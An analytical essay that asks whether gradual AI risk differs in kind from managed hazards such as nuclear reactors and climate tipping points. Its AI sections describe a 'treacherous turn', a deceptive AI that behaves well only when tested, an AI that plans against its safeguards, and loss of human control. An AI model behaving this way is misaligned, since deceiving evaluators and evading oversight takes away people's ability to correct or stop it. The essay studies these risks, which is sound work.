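# Whether gradual AI risk differs in kind from other managed technological risks

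## The question and what a difference in kind would mean

Modern societies live with several hazards that could kill or ruin very large numbers of people. Reactors can melt down, bank failures can wreck an economy, and attackers probe the computers that run hospitals and power grids. Regulators, treaty bodies and security teams work year after year to contain these hazards, but have not eliminated them. A managed risk is a serious hazard that society accepts and keeps in check through standing institutions.

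Artificial intelligence (AI) may or may not belong on that list. Much of the worry concerns misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. The outcome people fear most is loss of control, a state in which nobody can correct or stop the AI systems that matter. Gradual AI risk is the risk that AI reaches that state step by step, with no sudden jump far ahead of earlier systems. Some researchers think this is one more large hazard that institutions like the existing ones can handle. Others think something about AI would cause those institutions to fail even if it arrived slowly. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats a version of this disagreement, whether AI is "normal", as the fundamental question in the debate over the technology.

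### Why the early arguments needed a jump

For some years the question hardly came up, because the best-known case for worrying about AI assumed that very capable AI would arrive suddenly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a discontinuity, a leap in capability that leaves no time to learn from weaker systems. Adamczewski's essay *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) traced how much of the book's conclusion depended on that assumption.

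Most of the case for a difference in kind depended on a sudden jump in capability. Engineers usually make things safe by trial and error. A boiler bursts, somebody works out why, and the next boiler has a thicker wall. This only works if the early failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones for engineers to learn from them. If AI goes from harmless to overwhelming in one step, nobody gets the chance to learn from the first serious failure. The jump also supported Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad goals behaves well while people can still correct it and stops once they cannot. If progress were gradual, clumsy versions of this would probably appear first, in systems too weak to hide their goals or deceive anyone for long. Finally, the jump explained how a single system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over the rest of the world,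 which it could hardly do with rival systems close behind.

By 2019 several prominent people had stopped relying on the argument from discontinuity. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, two researchers on AI risk, still saw misalignment as the source of danger but did not assume a discontinuity. As Adamczewski summarises their view, companies deploy misaligned AIs throughout the economy, and human values gradually lose influence over the future. They seem to have left open whether that would count as an existential catastrophe. Other writers pointed to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people care about. Those dangers don't require a discontinuity either, though Adamczewski thought they were rarely existential in scale. He also noted that authors had generally worked out the newer arguments in less detail than the old one.

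AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives one of the shortest versions of the gradual argument. In this version, people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare. They will also build or select the systems for competence, which brings power, so AIs will end up directing the future. The argument includes no claim about speed. A commenter on Adamczewski's summary pointed out that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, whereas the gradual argument needs only a gap between AIs and people.

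Without the jump, though, it is harder to explain why AI is not an ordinary managed risk, as the same commenter pointed out. Anyone making the gradual argument has to explain why, if AI becomes dangerous by degrees, people would not notice the misalignment in weak systems and fix it there. They also have to explain why the remaining dangers are special to AI, when any important technology can arm malicious people or unsettle great powers.

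The commenter's partial answer was that early misalignment may be easy to see but still hard to fix, and that a system that is "aligned enough" will be too useful to withdraw. Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, each setting off a bitter political fight, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up. Both stories are plausible, but neither yet shows anything unusual about AI. Firms routinely sell useful products with known defects, and slowly worsening hazards have led to bitter political fights before.

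"Gradual" here means without sudden jumps, so gradual change can still be fast. One measure of AI progress is the length of software task that leading systems can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that this length has been doubling every three to four months since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. This growth has accelerated with no obvious jump, and institutions could still fail to keep up with it.

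### Normal technology and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for treating AI as an ordinary risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that the social effects will be hard to predict, which makes AI a more serious challenge for institutions.

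In their account, researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations slowly change how they work to use them. Benefits and harms both arise mainly at this last stage, so society gets many chances to step in, however fast the laboratories move. They compare the delay to electrification, which took some forty years after Edison's first central power station to deliver its productivity gains, because factory owners had to rearrange whole factories around the new motors. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. A sepsis-prediction tool from the medical software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals, and they think such failures keep complex models out of high-stakes work for a long time.

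The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also appeals to the record of regulation. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and early airlines all went through periods when competitors cut corners on safety, because workers and customers bore the consequences. Regulators shifted those consequences to the companies, and the races ended. Similarly, Cruise deployed self-driving cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. The essay acknowledges social media as a counterexample, since its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators have been slow. It leaves out military AI altogether. These are two large exceptions for an argument from precedent. The essay recommends resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and treats accumulating social damage as a greater concern than an AI takeover.

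Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misaligned systems would be filtered out early, because a system has to perform well in less important work before anyone gives it consequential work. A system that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would not be trusted with more important tasks. However, a deceptive system might pass this filter by behaving well only when it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" because developers can examine a model's internals, AI can help detect deception as well as commit it, and there are further defences outside the model. Much of their argument depends on whether detection keeps pace with deception, which is an empirical question.

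This framework should be strongest when AI progress is gradual. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) defended it "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one from AI that improves itself. If it fails even when progress is gradual, the cause must be something other than a discontinuity.

The opposing side holds that gradual arrival does not make a hazard ordinary. A 2025 exchange comes close to the point of disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity gets one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Clara Collier replied in *More Was Possible* that this rests on an undefended belief in a sharp takeoff, and that people get more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Max Harms answered in *Contra Collier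 on IABIED* that gradual progress gives practice on related and probably easier goals, not a second attempt at the real one. He compared the situation to detecting a killer asteroid late, when people have spacecraft and relevant experience but still get only one attempt.

The asteroid analogy supports less than Harms needs. Engineers could practise on harmless asteroids, and the practice would carry over because a dangerous one would respond to a push in the same way. Harms makes a stronger point next in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, almost in passing. An AI that clearly cannot take over the world has no use for schemes to do so, and the first one that can might also be the first to scheme seriously. In that case, researchers would draw the wrong lesson from weak systems. Harms does not claim to know that this will happen, and says that his argument does not depend on it. But it is the only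 possibility raised in the exchange that would make practice fail as a method, rather than only make it harder.

The two camps have since moved closer. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement from November 2025 by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the authors behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The scenario's authors also expect progress to be continuous. All five agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them and more cheaply, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagreed about what happens later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls outside the model to help manage the effects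 of AI, while the *AI 2027* authors expect such controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, which is a claim about a difference in kind. Williams adds that the best sceptical arguments are about how fast and how far AI will go, not about its direction, which matters to anyone who finds comfort in delay.

### A test for differences in kind

Each way of managing a risk depends on certain conditions, called here its conditions of management. A risk differs in kind from earlier ones if it makes one of these conditions fail, so that more of the same method does not help. A hazard can be larger, faster or newer than its predecessors without differing in kind, provided that more of the old methods would still control it.

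When a lake gets more crowded, the town can hire more lifeguards. If a current picks up, the lifeguards can move their chairs closer to the water, and if visitors bring a new sort of inflatable raft, they can learn how it tips over. But if the water turns so murky that nobody can see a swimmer go under, adding lifeguards won't help, because the method depends on seeing swimmers. This is a difference in kind. The town can still manage the risk by roping off the deep end or closing the lake, but it has to use a different method. A change in size or speed can also become a difference in kind if it breaks a condition the method depends on. For example, no number of lifeguards will help against a current that carries people off before anyone can reach them.

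AI could differ from each past risk without posing any difficulty that is new. It is plainly unlike a reactor, a bank or a bacterium, but listing such differences shows little, because each awkward feature of AI might also appear in some hazard that people already manage. AI would then combine old difficulties in a new way, which could still matter. For example, security teams cope with clever opponents partly by recovering from break-ins, which they can't do if a break-in causes irreversible damage.

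In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) takes the middle position that AI's typical effects are governable but its worst effects may not be. Under one of his proposed tests, which is close to the one above, governance is workable as long as audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, and is in trouble when harm grows faster than oversight.

Five conditions cover most of what the two sides dispute.

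1. The hazard does not plan against its safeguards. An earthquake or a failing valve is a passive hazard, which does not respond to safeguards at all. A bacterial population is an adaptive hazard: it changes under the pressure of a drug but plans nothing. A burglar is a strategic hazard, an agent that learns about the safeguards and chooses its actions accordingly. The claim about advanced AI is that it belongs with the burglar, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself accepts that leading models have already shown some deception.

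2. People can survive errors and correct them. This is the condition that the discontinuity used to remove at a stroke. Without it, critics need some other source of irreversibility, a change that people cannot undo by removing its cause, or not in any useful time.

3. Competent and independent people can judge the hazard. An inspector has to understand the plant and must not owe its owner a favour. AI could weaken both requirements, if experts come to depend on the systems they assess or if, as arguments about gradual disempowerment have it, institutions hand their decisions to AI bit by bit.

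4. There is an agreed measure. Regulators need some way to tell whether the hazard is growing. Here Narayanan and Kapoor supply their opponents with material. They argue that standard AI tests say little about effects in the world: GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, which showed very little about whether it could practise law. They would track adoption and the balance between attack and defence in each field, but nobody has yet made a single accepted number out of these.

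5. The hazard has a bounded domain. A reactor has a fence and a licence holder. AI is a general-purpose technology, one that most sectors of the economy use, and Narayanan and Kapoor answer by dividing it up, so that aviation regulators deal with AI in aircraft and medical regulators with AI in hospitals. That works for harms that stay inside a sector.

Existing hazards do not all meet these conditions either, and a hazard can be managed without being managed well. Makrehchi is reassured that institutions eventually absorbed every great disruption in history, but one of those he lists is the Black Death, which killed a great many people first. His list is also subject to survivorship bias, since only a civilisation that survived every disruption on it could draw it up. The safety races that Narayanan and Kapoor describe did end, but by their dating the one in mining lasted from the nineteenth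 century into the twentieth, and miners kept dying in the meantime. How reassuring it is to call AI an ordinary risk therefore depends on how often safeguards against ordinary risks have failed, how long correction took, and whether there was time for it.

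## Nuclear reactor safety

Nuclear power is the usual first comparison for AI because it can fail catastrophically, yet governments still license it. About 440 power reactors run worldwide. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides who may build and run them. A reactor is a passive hazard, so the usual methods of managing risk should work here if they work anywhere.

### How regulators keep a reactor safe

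Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a plant that has shut down still needs cooling for a long time. If the cooling fails, the fuel overheats, melts and releases radioactive material. Much of reactor safety therefore involves keeping the fuel covered with water.

Regulators sort possible events by how often they expect them. A plant must get through ordinary disturbances, which happen at least once in its life, without fuel damage. Design-basis accidents, such as a large break in a cooling pipe, are more serious. Nobody expects one during the life of a given plant, but designers must plan for it. Regulators allow some fuel damage in such an accident, as long as the consequences outside the site stay within set limits. In severe accidents, which are rarer still, several things fail together and the core may melt.

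Several barriers separate the fuel from the public. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the core, and in most designs a thick concrete building encloses the vessel. Engineers call this defence in depth, and they assume any one layer may fail. When part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the building kept in most of the radioactive material, but the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building.

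An operator needs a licence before it can run a plant. NRC staff review the application, an independent expert panel (the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards) advises on the hazards, and members of the public can contest the application at a hearing. Inspectors keep visiting once the plant is open.

### Multiplying out an accident

Severe accidents usually come from combinations of failures, and there are far too many combinations to write a rule for each. Since the 1970s the NRC has therefore also used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely a system is to fail by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to failure. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains that the analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. An event tree sets out the answers as branches.

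As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a plant loses its connection to the power grid once every 20 years, a rate of 0.05 a year. It then needs one of its two diesel generators to run the cooling pumps, and each generator fails to start one time in 50. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 2,500, a probability of 0.0004. When both fail, the crew has a few hours of battery power in which to restore electricity, and fails one time in five.

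| After the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.05 × 0.9996 | about 0.05 | safe |
| Both fail, crew restores power in time | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.8 | 0.000016 | safe |
| Both fail, crew does not restore power in time | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.2 | 0.000004 | core damage |

The last path leads to core damage about once in 250,000 years, assuming the two generators fail independently. Suppose one grid failure in 500 comes from a flood that also disables both generators. This adds a path with a frequency of 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.2, or 0.00002 per year, which is five times the original figure. An analyst who left out the flood would underestimate the frequency of core damage by a factor of six, even with perfect data on the generators.

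In 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators, and three cores melted. The neighbouring plant, Fukushima Daini, also flooded, but it kept one of its four outside power lines, and its crew prevented any core damage.

Real assessments are much bigger. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 starting events, 309 event trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation. The paper also notes that nobody can prove that such a list of accident sequences is complete.

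Adding up the frequencies of all the paths to core damage gives the core damage frequency. This is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) in which the core loses its water, heats up and suffers severe damage. It is a summary risk metric, one agreed number that a regime uses to track its hazard. The NRC uses it as a stand-in for goals that are harder to calculate, such as keeping a plant from adding more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer that people nearby already face.

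International guidelines set the target for core damage at one in 10,000 per reactor-year for old plants and one in 100,000 for new ones. The NRC's subsidiary goal is one in 10,000. A second, stricter target covers large early releases of radioactive material, which would reach people before they could take shelter or leave. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, finds wide margins between these targets and the health goals, so a plant could probably miss its target by a fair amount and still meet the health goals.

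Probabilistic risk assessment has been useful mainly for finding weak points. In the 1980s, assessments showed how dangerous a total loss of power could be, and in 1988 the NRC required every plant to be able to survive one for a set time. Wheatley and colleagues think the method is much better at comparing options than at estimating absolute risk. In its study of five American plants, the NRC warned readers to be cautious about any core damage estimate below one in 100,000, which is where the target for new plants lies.

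### The record against the estimates

Reactors have now run long enough to check predicted rates of core melts against experience, at least roughly. The first major American assessment, in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and later assessments commonly put it between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, found one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years in the historical record.

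*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) excludes military and experimental reactors and counts four severe accidents: Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years. Because four accidents is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the accident rate is wide, from one per 1,442 reactor-years to one per 13,548.

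If 443 reactors run for 25 years, they accumulate 11,075 reactor-years. At the observed rate, the world should expect about three core melts in that time. The expected number would be about 0.55 at the 1975 estimate of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and 0.11 at the target for new plants.

The accident record contradicts some estimates more strongly than others. If every reactor had a true rate of one in 10,000, the chance of four or more meltdowns by now would be about 6%, so the record doesn't refute that rate, which is the target for older plants. At one in 20,000 the chance falls below 1%, and at one in 100,000 it is less than one in 50,000. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) made a more careful comparison using Bayesian methods, which start from a range of possible accident rates and give more weight to those that fit the evidence. He concluded that the record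 rules out the industry's analyses at a very high level of confidence, even if safety standards varied over time and between regions. He also argued that the industry's position on who should pay for accidents shows that it has privately reached the same view.

One of the two main replies from defenders of the estimates is about how to count accidents. Fukushima was one accident or three, depending on whether one counts causes or melted cores, and some people would leave out Chernobyl because its design was so unusual. These choices don't matter very much. Wheatley and colleagues count five melted cores, three of them at Fukushima, and get one per 3,000 reactor-years. Even counting only Three Mile Island and a single accident at Fukushima gives about one per 7,400 reactor-years over the same period.

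The better reply is that the world average doesn't describe any actual reactor. Siu and colleagues, who work for the NRC, point out that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as identical, though their designs, sites and operating practices differ a great deal. Reactors have also improved. To measure this, Wheatley and colleagues used precursors, which are near misses that would have become core damage if a few more things had gone wrong. They assigned each American near miss a probability of having led to core damage, added up the probabilities and divided by the years of operation. On this measure, core damage frequency in the US fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island, to roughly the level in the industry's current assessments.

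The improvement is probably real, but its size is less certain. The near-miss probabilities come from the same kind of model they are meant to check, and the NRC's models failed to capture 30% of the significant American near misses between 2000 and 2010. Rose and Sweeting looked for signs of learning in two databases of smaller incidents. The incident rate fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010 in one database, but showed no clear trend in the other.

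### What the accidents cost

*Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) lists 184 nuclear incidents and accidents between 1950 and 2014 and estimates the cost of each. It puts the cost of Chernobyl at about $32 billion and Fukushima at no less than $170 billion, together more than all the others combined. Each of the two accidents also displaced more than 100,000 people. At Chernobyl about 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths differ widely.

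Accidents have become less frequent since Chernobyl, but losses are so uneven that the average is a poor guide to a typical year. Wheatley and colleagues estimate at least a 50% chance of another Chernobyl-scale accident within 30 to 60 years, and of another Fukushima-scale accident within 65 to 150 years, with large uncertainty in both estimates. The expected annual loss depends mostly on how bad an accident can get. It is about $1.5 billion if Fukushima is the worst possible accident, and $5.5 billion if one ten times worse can happen.

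Still, the total cost of accidents is bearable. Wheatley and Kröger's team assumed that a core damage accident costs society $100 billion on average and happens once in 10,000 reactor-years. That comes to about 0.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, several times less than the cost of the harm from fossil fuels. At the historical accident rate, it would be about 0.3 cents. Regulators seem to have underestimated the accident rate, their most important number, several-fold for decades. The error was tolerable because even the worst accidents did limited damage. Operators then used the accidents to make other reactors safer, so the industry's good record depended on its mistakes being survivable.

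### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a pessimistic explanation for the gap between estimates and experience. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are bound to have accidents that nobody can foresee, because their parts interact in unexpected ways (interactive complexity) and trouble in one part spreads quickly to others (tight coupling). In his main example, Three Mile Island, several trivial faults combined. A little moisture from a blocked filter shut off the flow of cooling water. The valves on the backup system were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have alerted the operators. Then a relief valve stuck, and its indicator light was wrong. Rose and Sweeting think that their accident count supports Perrow.

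Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks Perrow gave up too soon. Dulac, Marais and Leveson's *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) agrees with him that backup systems add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But the paper counts backups among the least effective ways to make a system safer. Designers can also remove the hazard, use less dangerous materials, simplify the system, or separate its parts so that problems can't spread. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Engineers can also prepare for accidents without foreseeing every cause, as they do when they equip ships with lifeboats.

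This answers Perrow's claim that extra safety always means extra complexity, but it sacrifices some of the speed and efficiency for which people build complicated, tightly connected systems. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that this trade-off is partly political and moral. One part of their advice applies fairly well to AI. A company may not be able to simplify a large neural network, but it can decide not to connect the network to its payroll, email and power supply all at once.

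John Downer, a sociologist of technology, uses the term "epistemic accidents" for accidents that come from reasonable but false engineering beliefs. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. Its designers had divided the metal skin into small panels so that a crack would open one panel and stop. They had good reasons to believe this would work, but it did not. Epistemic accidents are more likely in highly innovative systems, and they are likely to happen again until engineers learn what they had misunderstood.

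Downer (2024) concludes in *Rational Accidents* that tests and models cannot establish the extreme reliability that society wants from its most dangerous technologies. To be 95% confident that a reactor design melts down less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, an engineer would need to observe about 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. All the reactors in the world would take almost 700 years to accumulate that much operating time. Models can make up for the missing data only by assuming that tests resemble real life and that the list of possible failures is complete, but those assumptions might be wrong.

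Yet airliners do reach this sort of reliability. In Downer's account, manufacturers change their designs slowly, fly them for enormous numbers of hours, and investigate every crash until they understand it. He attributes the reliability to this long history of accidents in nearly identical machines, and thinks the formal calculations get more credit than they deserve. Reactors are fewer and more varied, and hundreds of meltdowns would be an unacceptable way to learn, so he doubts that we can infer much about other technologies from the airliner's safety record. He may give too little weight to what reactor operators learn from near misses, but those lessons help only if the near misses resemble the accident operators need to prevent.

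### What reactor regulation presupposes

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons. Critics of the comparison usually say that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect, and changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it does not hold, because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Applying this approach to reactor safety means examining the assumptions behind the safety method.

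Nuclear reactor safety depends on known physics. Engineers can calculate how heat builds up in a core and how much water will carry it away. AI developers know the mathematics of training, but they can't use it to work out what the trained system will do. AI therefore does not meet this condition at all, and hiring more inspectors would not help. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024), in *When Code Isn't Law*, make this their main objection to copying older regulation. Because the behaviour of such systems emerges from training, inspectors cannot directly analyse them or audit them against a rule. They still want an expert agency with powers to license AI and to step in quickly. The agency would contain today's opaque models while researchers look for kinds of AI that people can prove safe, so part of their solution is to change the technology to suit the older method of regulation.

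Stable designs are another requirement. Most reactors belong to a few design families, so experience at one plant is useful at others. Leading AI developers release new models every few months, and good behaviour in one model is only weak evidence that its successor will behave well. Developers could choose to keep a model in service for years and study its failures, as aircraft makers do, but competition gives them little reason to.

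The method also needs failures that analysts can list. Even for reactors the list is incomplete, as the missing near misses show. But reactor analysts don't need to observe many meltdowns, because they can build their estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, of which there are plenty to observe. Siu and colleagues think that treating such parts as interchangeable is roughly valid, although treating whole plants that way is not. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Its developers can also miss failures that look obvious later. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot misbehaved in long conversations, and according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, its makers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a handful of turns. An AI that planned against its safeguards would make the method even less reliable, because it could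 make the failures coincide. Analysts of bioterrorism have already met this difficulty with human opponents.

A reactor also has a known safe state, a cold core under water, although reaching it is difficult because the fuel stays hot and needs cooling for weeks after shutdown. Current AI compares fairly well on this point, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers without weeks of cooling afterward. But nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. And if hospitals and banks come to depend on a system, switching it off could itself cause an accident.

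Licensing works best when there are few sites, and power reactors are few, large and easy to find. The most advanced AI models also come from a small number of companies with very large data centres, so a regulator could license their training in much the same way. The running copies would be harder to license, because a finished model can serve millions of people at once, and smaller developers can often produce something similar a year or two later.

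The last condition is that most of the harm stays local. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay when they argue that AI accidents should be compared to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no similar race in nuclear power. A country that ran unsafe reactors would mainly hurt itself, and fear of accidents caused a backlash that held the industry back in many places. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same with AI, since a government that lets its hospitals use bad software will harm its own patients.

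That argument is persuasive for accidents that come from the use of otherwise harmless applications. But if thousands of organisations in many countries use the same model, they share its defects, much as the two generators were exposed to the same flood. Their accidents are then not independent, and adding up local risks will underestimate the total. Misalignment raises the further problem of how bad the worst case could be. Making the assumed worst nuclear accident ten times as bad raised the expected cost of nuclear accidents almost fourfold, and nobody knows what limit to assume for loss of control over AI.

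Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the question. If they are right, a frequency like one in 10,000 is the wrong way to express the risk of misalignment. AI also has no agreed counterpart to core damage frequency so far.

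### Safety cases and the power to refuse

AI developers can borrow from reactor regulation without such a number. For example, they have tried to borrow the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators use safety cases in discussions with regulators, and the car and aviation industries have their own versions. A safety case makes the developer responsible for explaining why the system is safe, so regulators don't have to prove that it is unsafe.

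*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases for the most advanced models, and the UK's AI Safety Institute has taken up the idea. So far this seems to have produced more proposals and trial arguments than proven safeguards. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) found that questions remained unanswered, and that traditional safety cases would struggle to show AI to be as certain as nuclear uses require. Downer's argument also applies, since a safety case can be careful and logical but still wrong. Perhaps more important, a nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator who can refuse the licence, whereas an AI developer usually decides for itself whether its argument is good enough.

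A regulator's power to refuse a licence depends on politics, which have changed in the United States. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its regulations, a change that K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls a "wholesale revision". The first large result was Part 53, an optional route to a licence, announced in March 2026 (NRC, 2026). The old rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 covers any type of reactor and gives applicants more freedom to justify a design by risk analysis. In July, the NRC proposed a further 553 pages of changes, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes as perhaps its most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation.

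The NRC has also changed its hearings on contested licences, which often used to take years. Under the rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most should take about a year, and they will begin before NRC staff finish their technical review. Another rule lets the NRC draw on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The independent advisory committee will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

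The NRC says that the hearing rule leaves its safety standards unchanged, and the committee's chairman supports the narrower role. An opinion column in the trade publication Fierce Network argues that the administration is deliberately reducing the agency's ability to say no. Focusing the committee on new designs makes sense if Downer is right that hidden errors are most likely there. Letting developers justify those designs by risk analysis is more worrying, because analysts will have the least operating experience with them. Counting accidents won't settle the argument soon. The US has about 100 reactors, so at one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years it should expect one a century, or two if the new rules doubled the risk.

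## Climate change and irreversible thresholds

Reactor operators could learn from Three Mile Island and Fukushima because most of the world's other reactors were still running safely afterwards. There is only one climate, so there would be no others in which to apply the lessons of a failure. Burning coal, oil and gas adds heat-trapping carbon dioxide to the air, and the world is now about 1.4°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. No single year's emissions make much difference, but parts of the climate may shift suddenly as the world slowly warms, and some of those shifts would continue even if the warming stopped.

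### How a slow push causes a sudden jump

If a canoeist leans a little to one side and sits up again, the canoe rights itself. If they lean too far it capsizes, and moving back to the old position won't turn it upright. Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk (2025), in *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model*, use a simple equation with the same behaviour to represent ice sheets, ocean currents and the Amazon rainforest:

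dx/dt = x − x³ + c

Here x is the state of a system such as an ice sheet, near −1 when the ice is intact and near +1 when it is gone. The number c is the push from warming, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes.

With no push (c = 0), x stays still where x − x³ = 0, which happens at −1, 0 and +1. The states at −1 and +1 are stable, because the system returns to them after a small disturbance. The state at 0 is unstable and is the dividing line between them, since x moves to −1 from any value below 0 and to +1 from any value above it.

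As c rises, the lower stable state and the dividing line move towards each other. They meet at x = −0.577, where the slope of x − x³, which is 1 − 3x², equals zero. This happens when the push c reaches the square root of 4/27, or about 0.385. Above that value the lower state no longer exists, so the system has to move to the upper one.

| Stage | Push (c) | Where the system settles (x) |
|---|---|---|
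| Start | 0 | −1.00 |
| Push grows | 0.30 | −0.79 |
| Just below the threshold | 0.38 | −0.63 |
| Just above the threshold | 0.39 | 1.16 |
| Push removed | 0 | 1.00 |
| Push reversed | −0.38 | 0.63 |
| Past the second threshold | −0.39 | −1.16 |

Raising c from 0 to 0.38 moves the system by 0.37, and raising it another 0.01 moves the system by about 1.8. Returning c to 0 leaves the system in the upper state, and it drops back only when c falls below −0.385. Physicists call this hysteresis. The system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions, so removing the cause is not enough to reverse the effect.

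The safety margin shrinks well before the jump. With no push (c = 0), a sudden shock such as a drought has to move x by 1.0 to tip the system. A shock of 0.45 is enough at c = 0.3, and a shock of 0.11 is enough at c = 0.38. Recovery from small shocks also becomes about ten times slower between c = 0 and c = 0.38, and researchers can look for this slowing as an early warning.

The system can pass the threshold briefly and still recover. If c returns to zero while x is still below zero, the system slides back to where it started. A push of 0.395 takes about three times as long to carry the system across as a push of 0.485. The time people have to reverse the push therefore depends on how far they overshoot the threshold and how slowly the system moves.

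### Where the thresholds lie

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence from past climates, observations and computer models. It defines a climate tipping point as a level of warming beyond which a change in part of the climate system sustains itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level. Where that ground slopes down inland, retreat exposes thicker ice, which flows into the sea more quickly.

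The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools and sinks. Meltwater from Greenland makes the surface water too light to sink easily, so the current slows, brings less salt and slows further. The Amazon recycles about a third of its own rain, so when it loses trees, the remaining trees get less rain.

| Part of the climate | Best estimate of threshold | Range | Time to complete the change |
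|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3°C | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1–3°C | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| East Antarctic basins below sea level | 3°C | 2–6°C | 2,000 years (500–10,000) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2–6°C | 100 years (50–200) |
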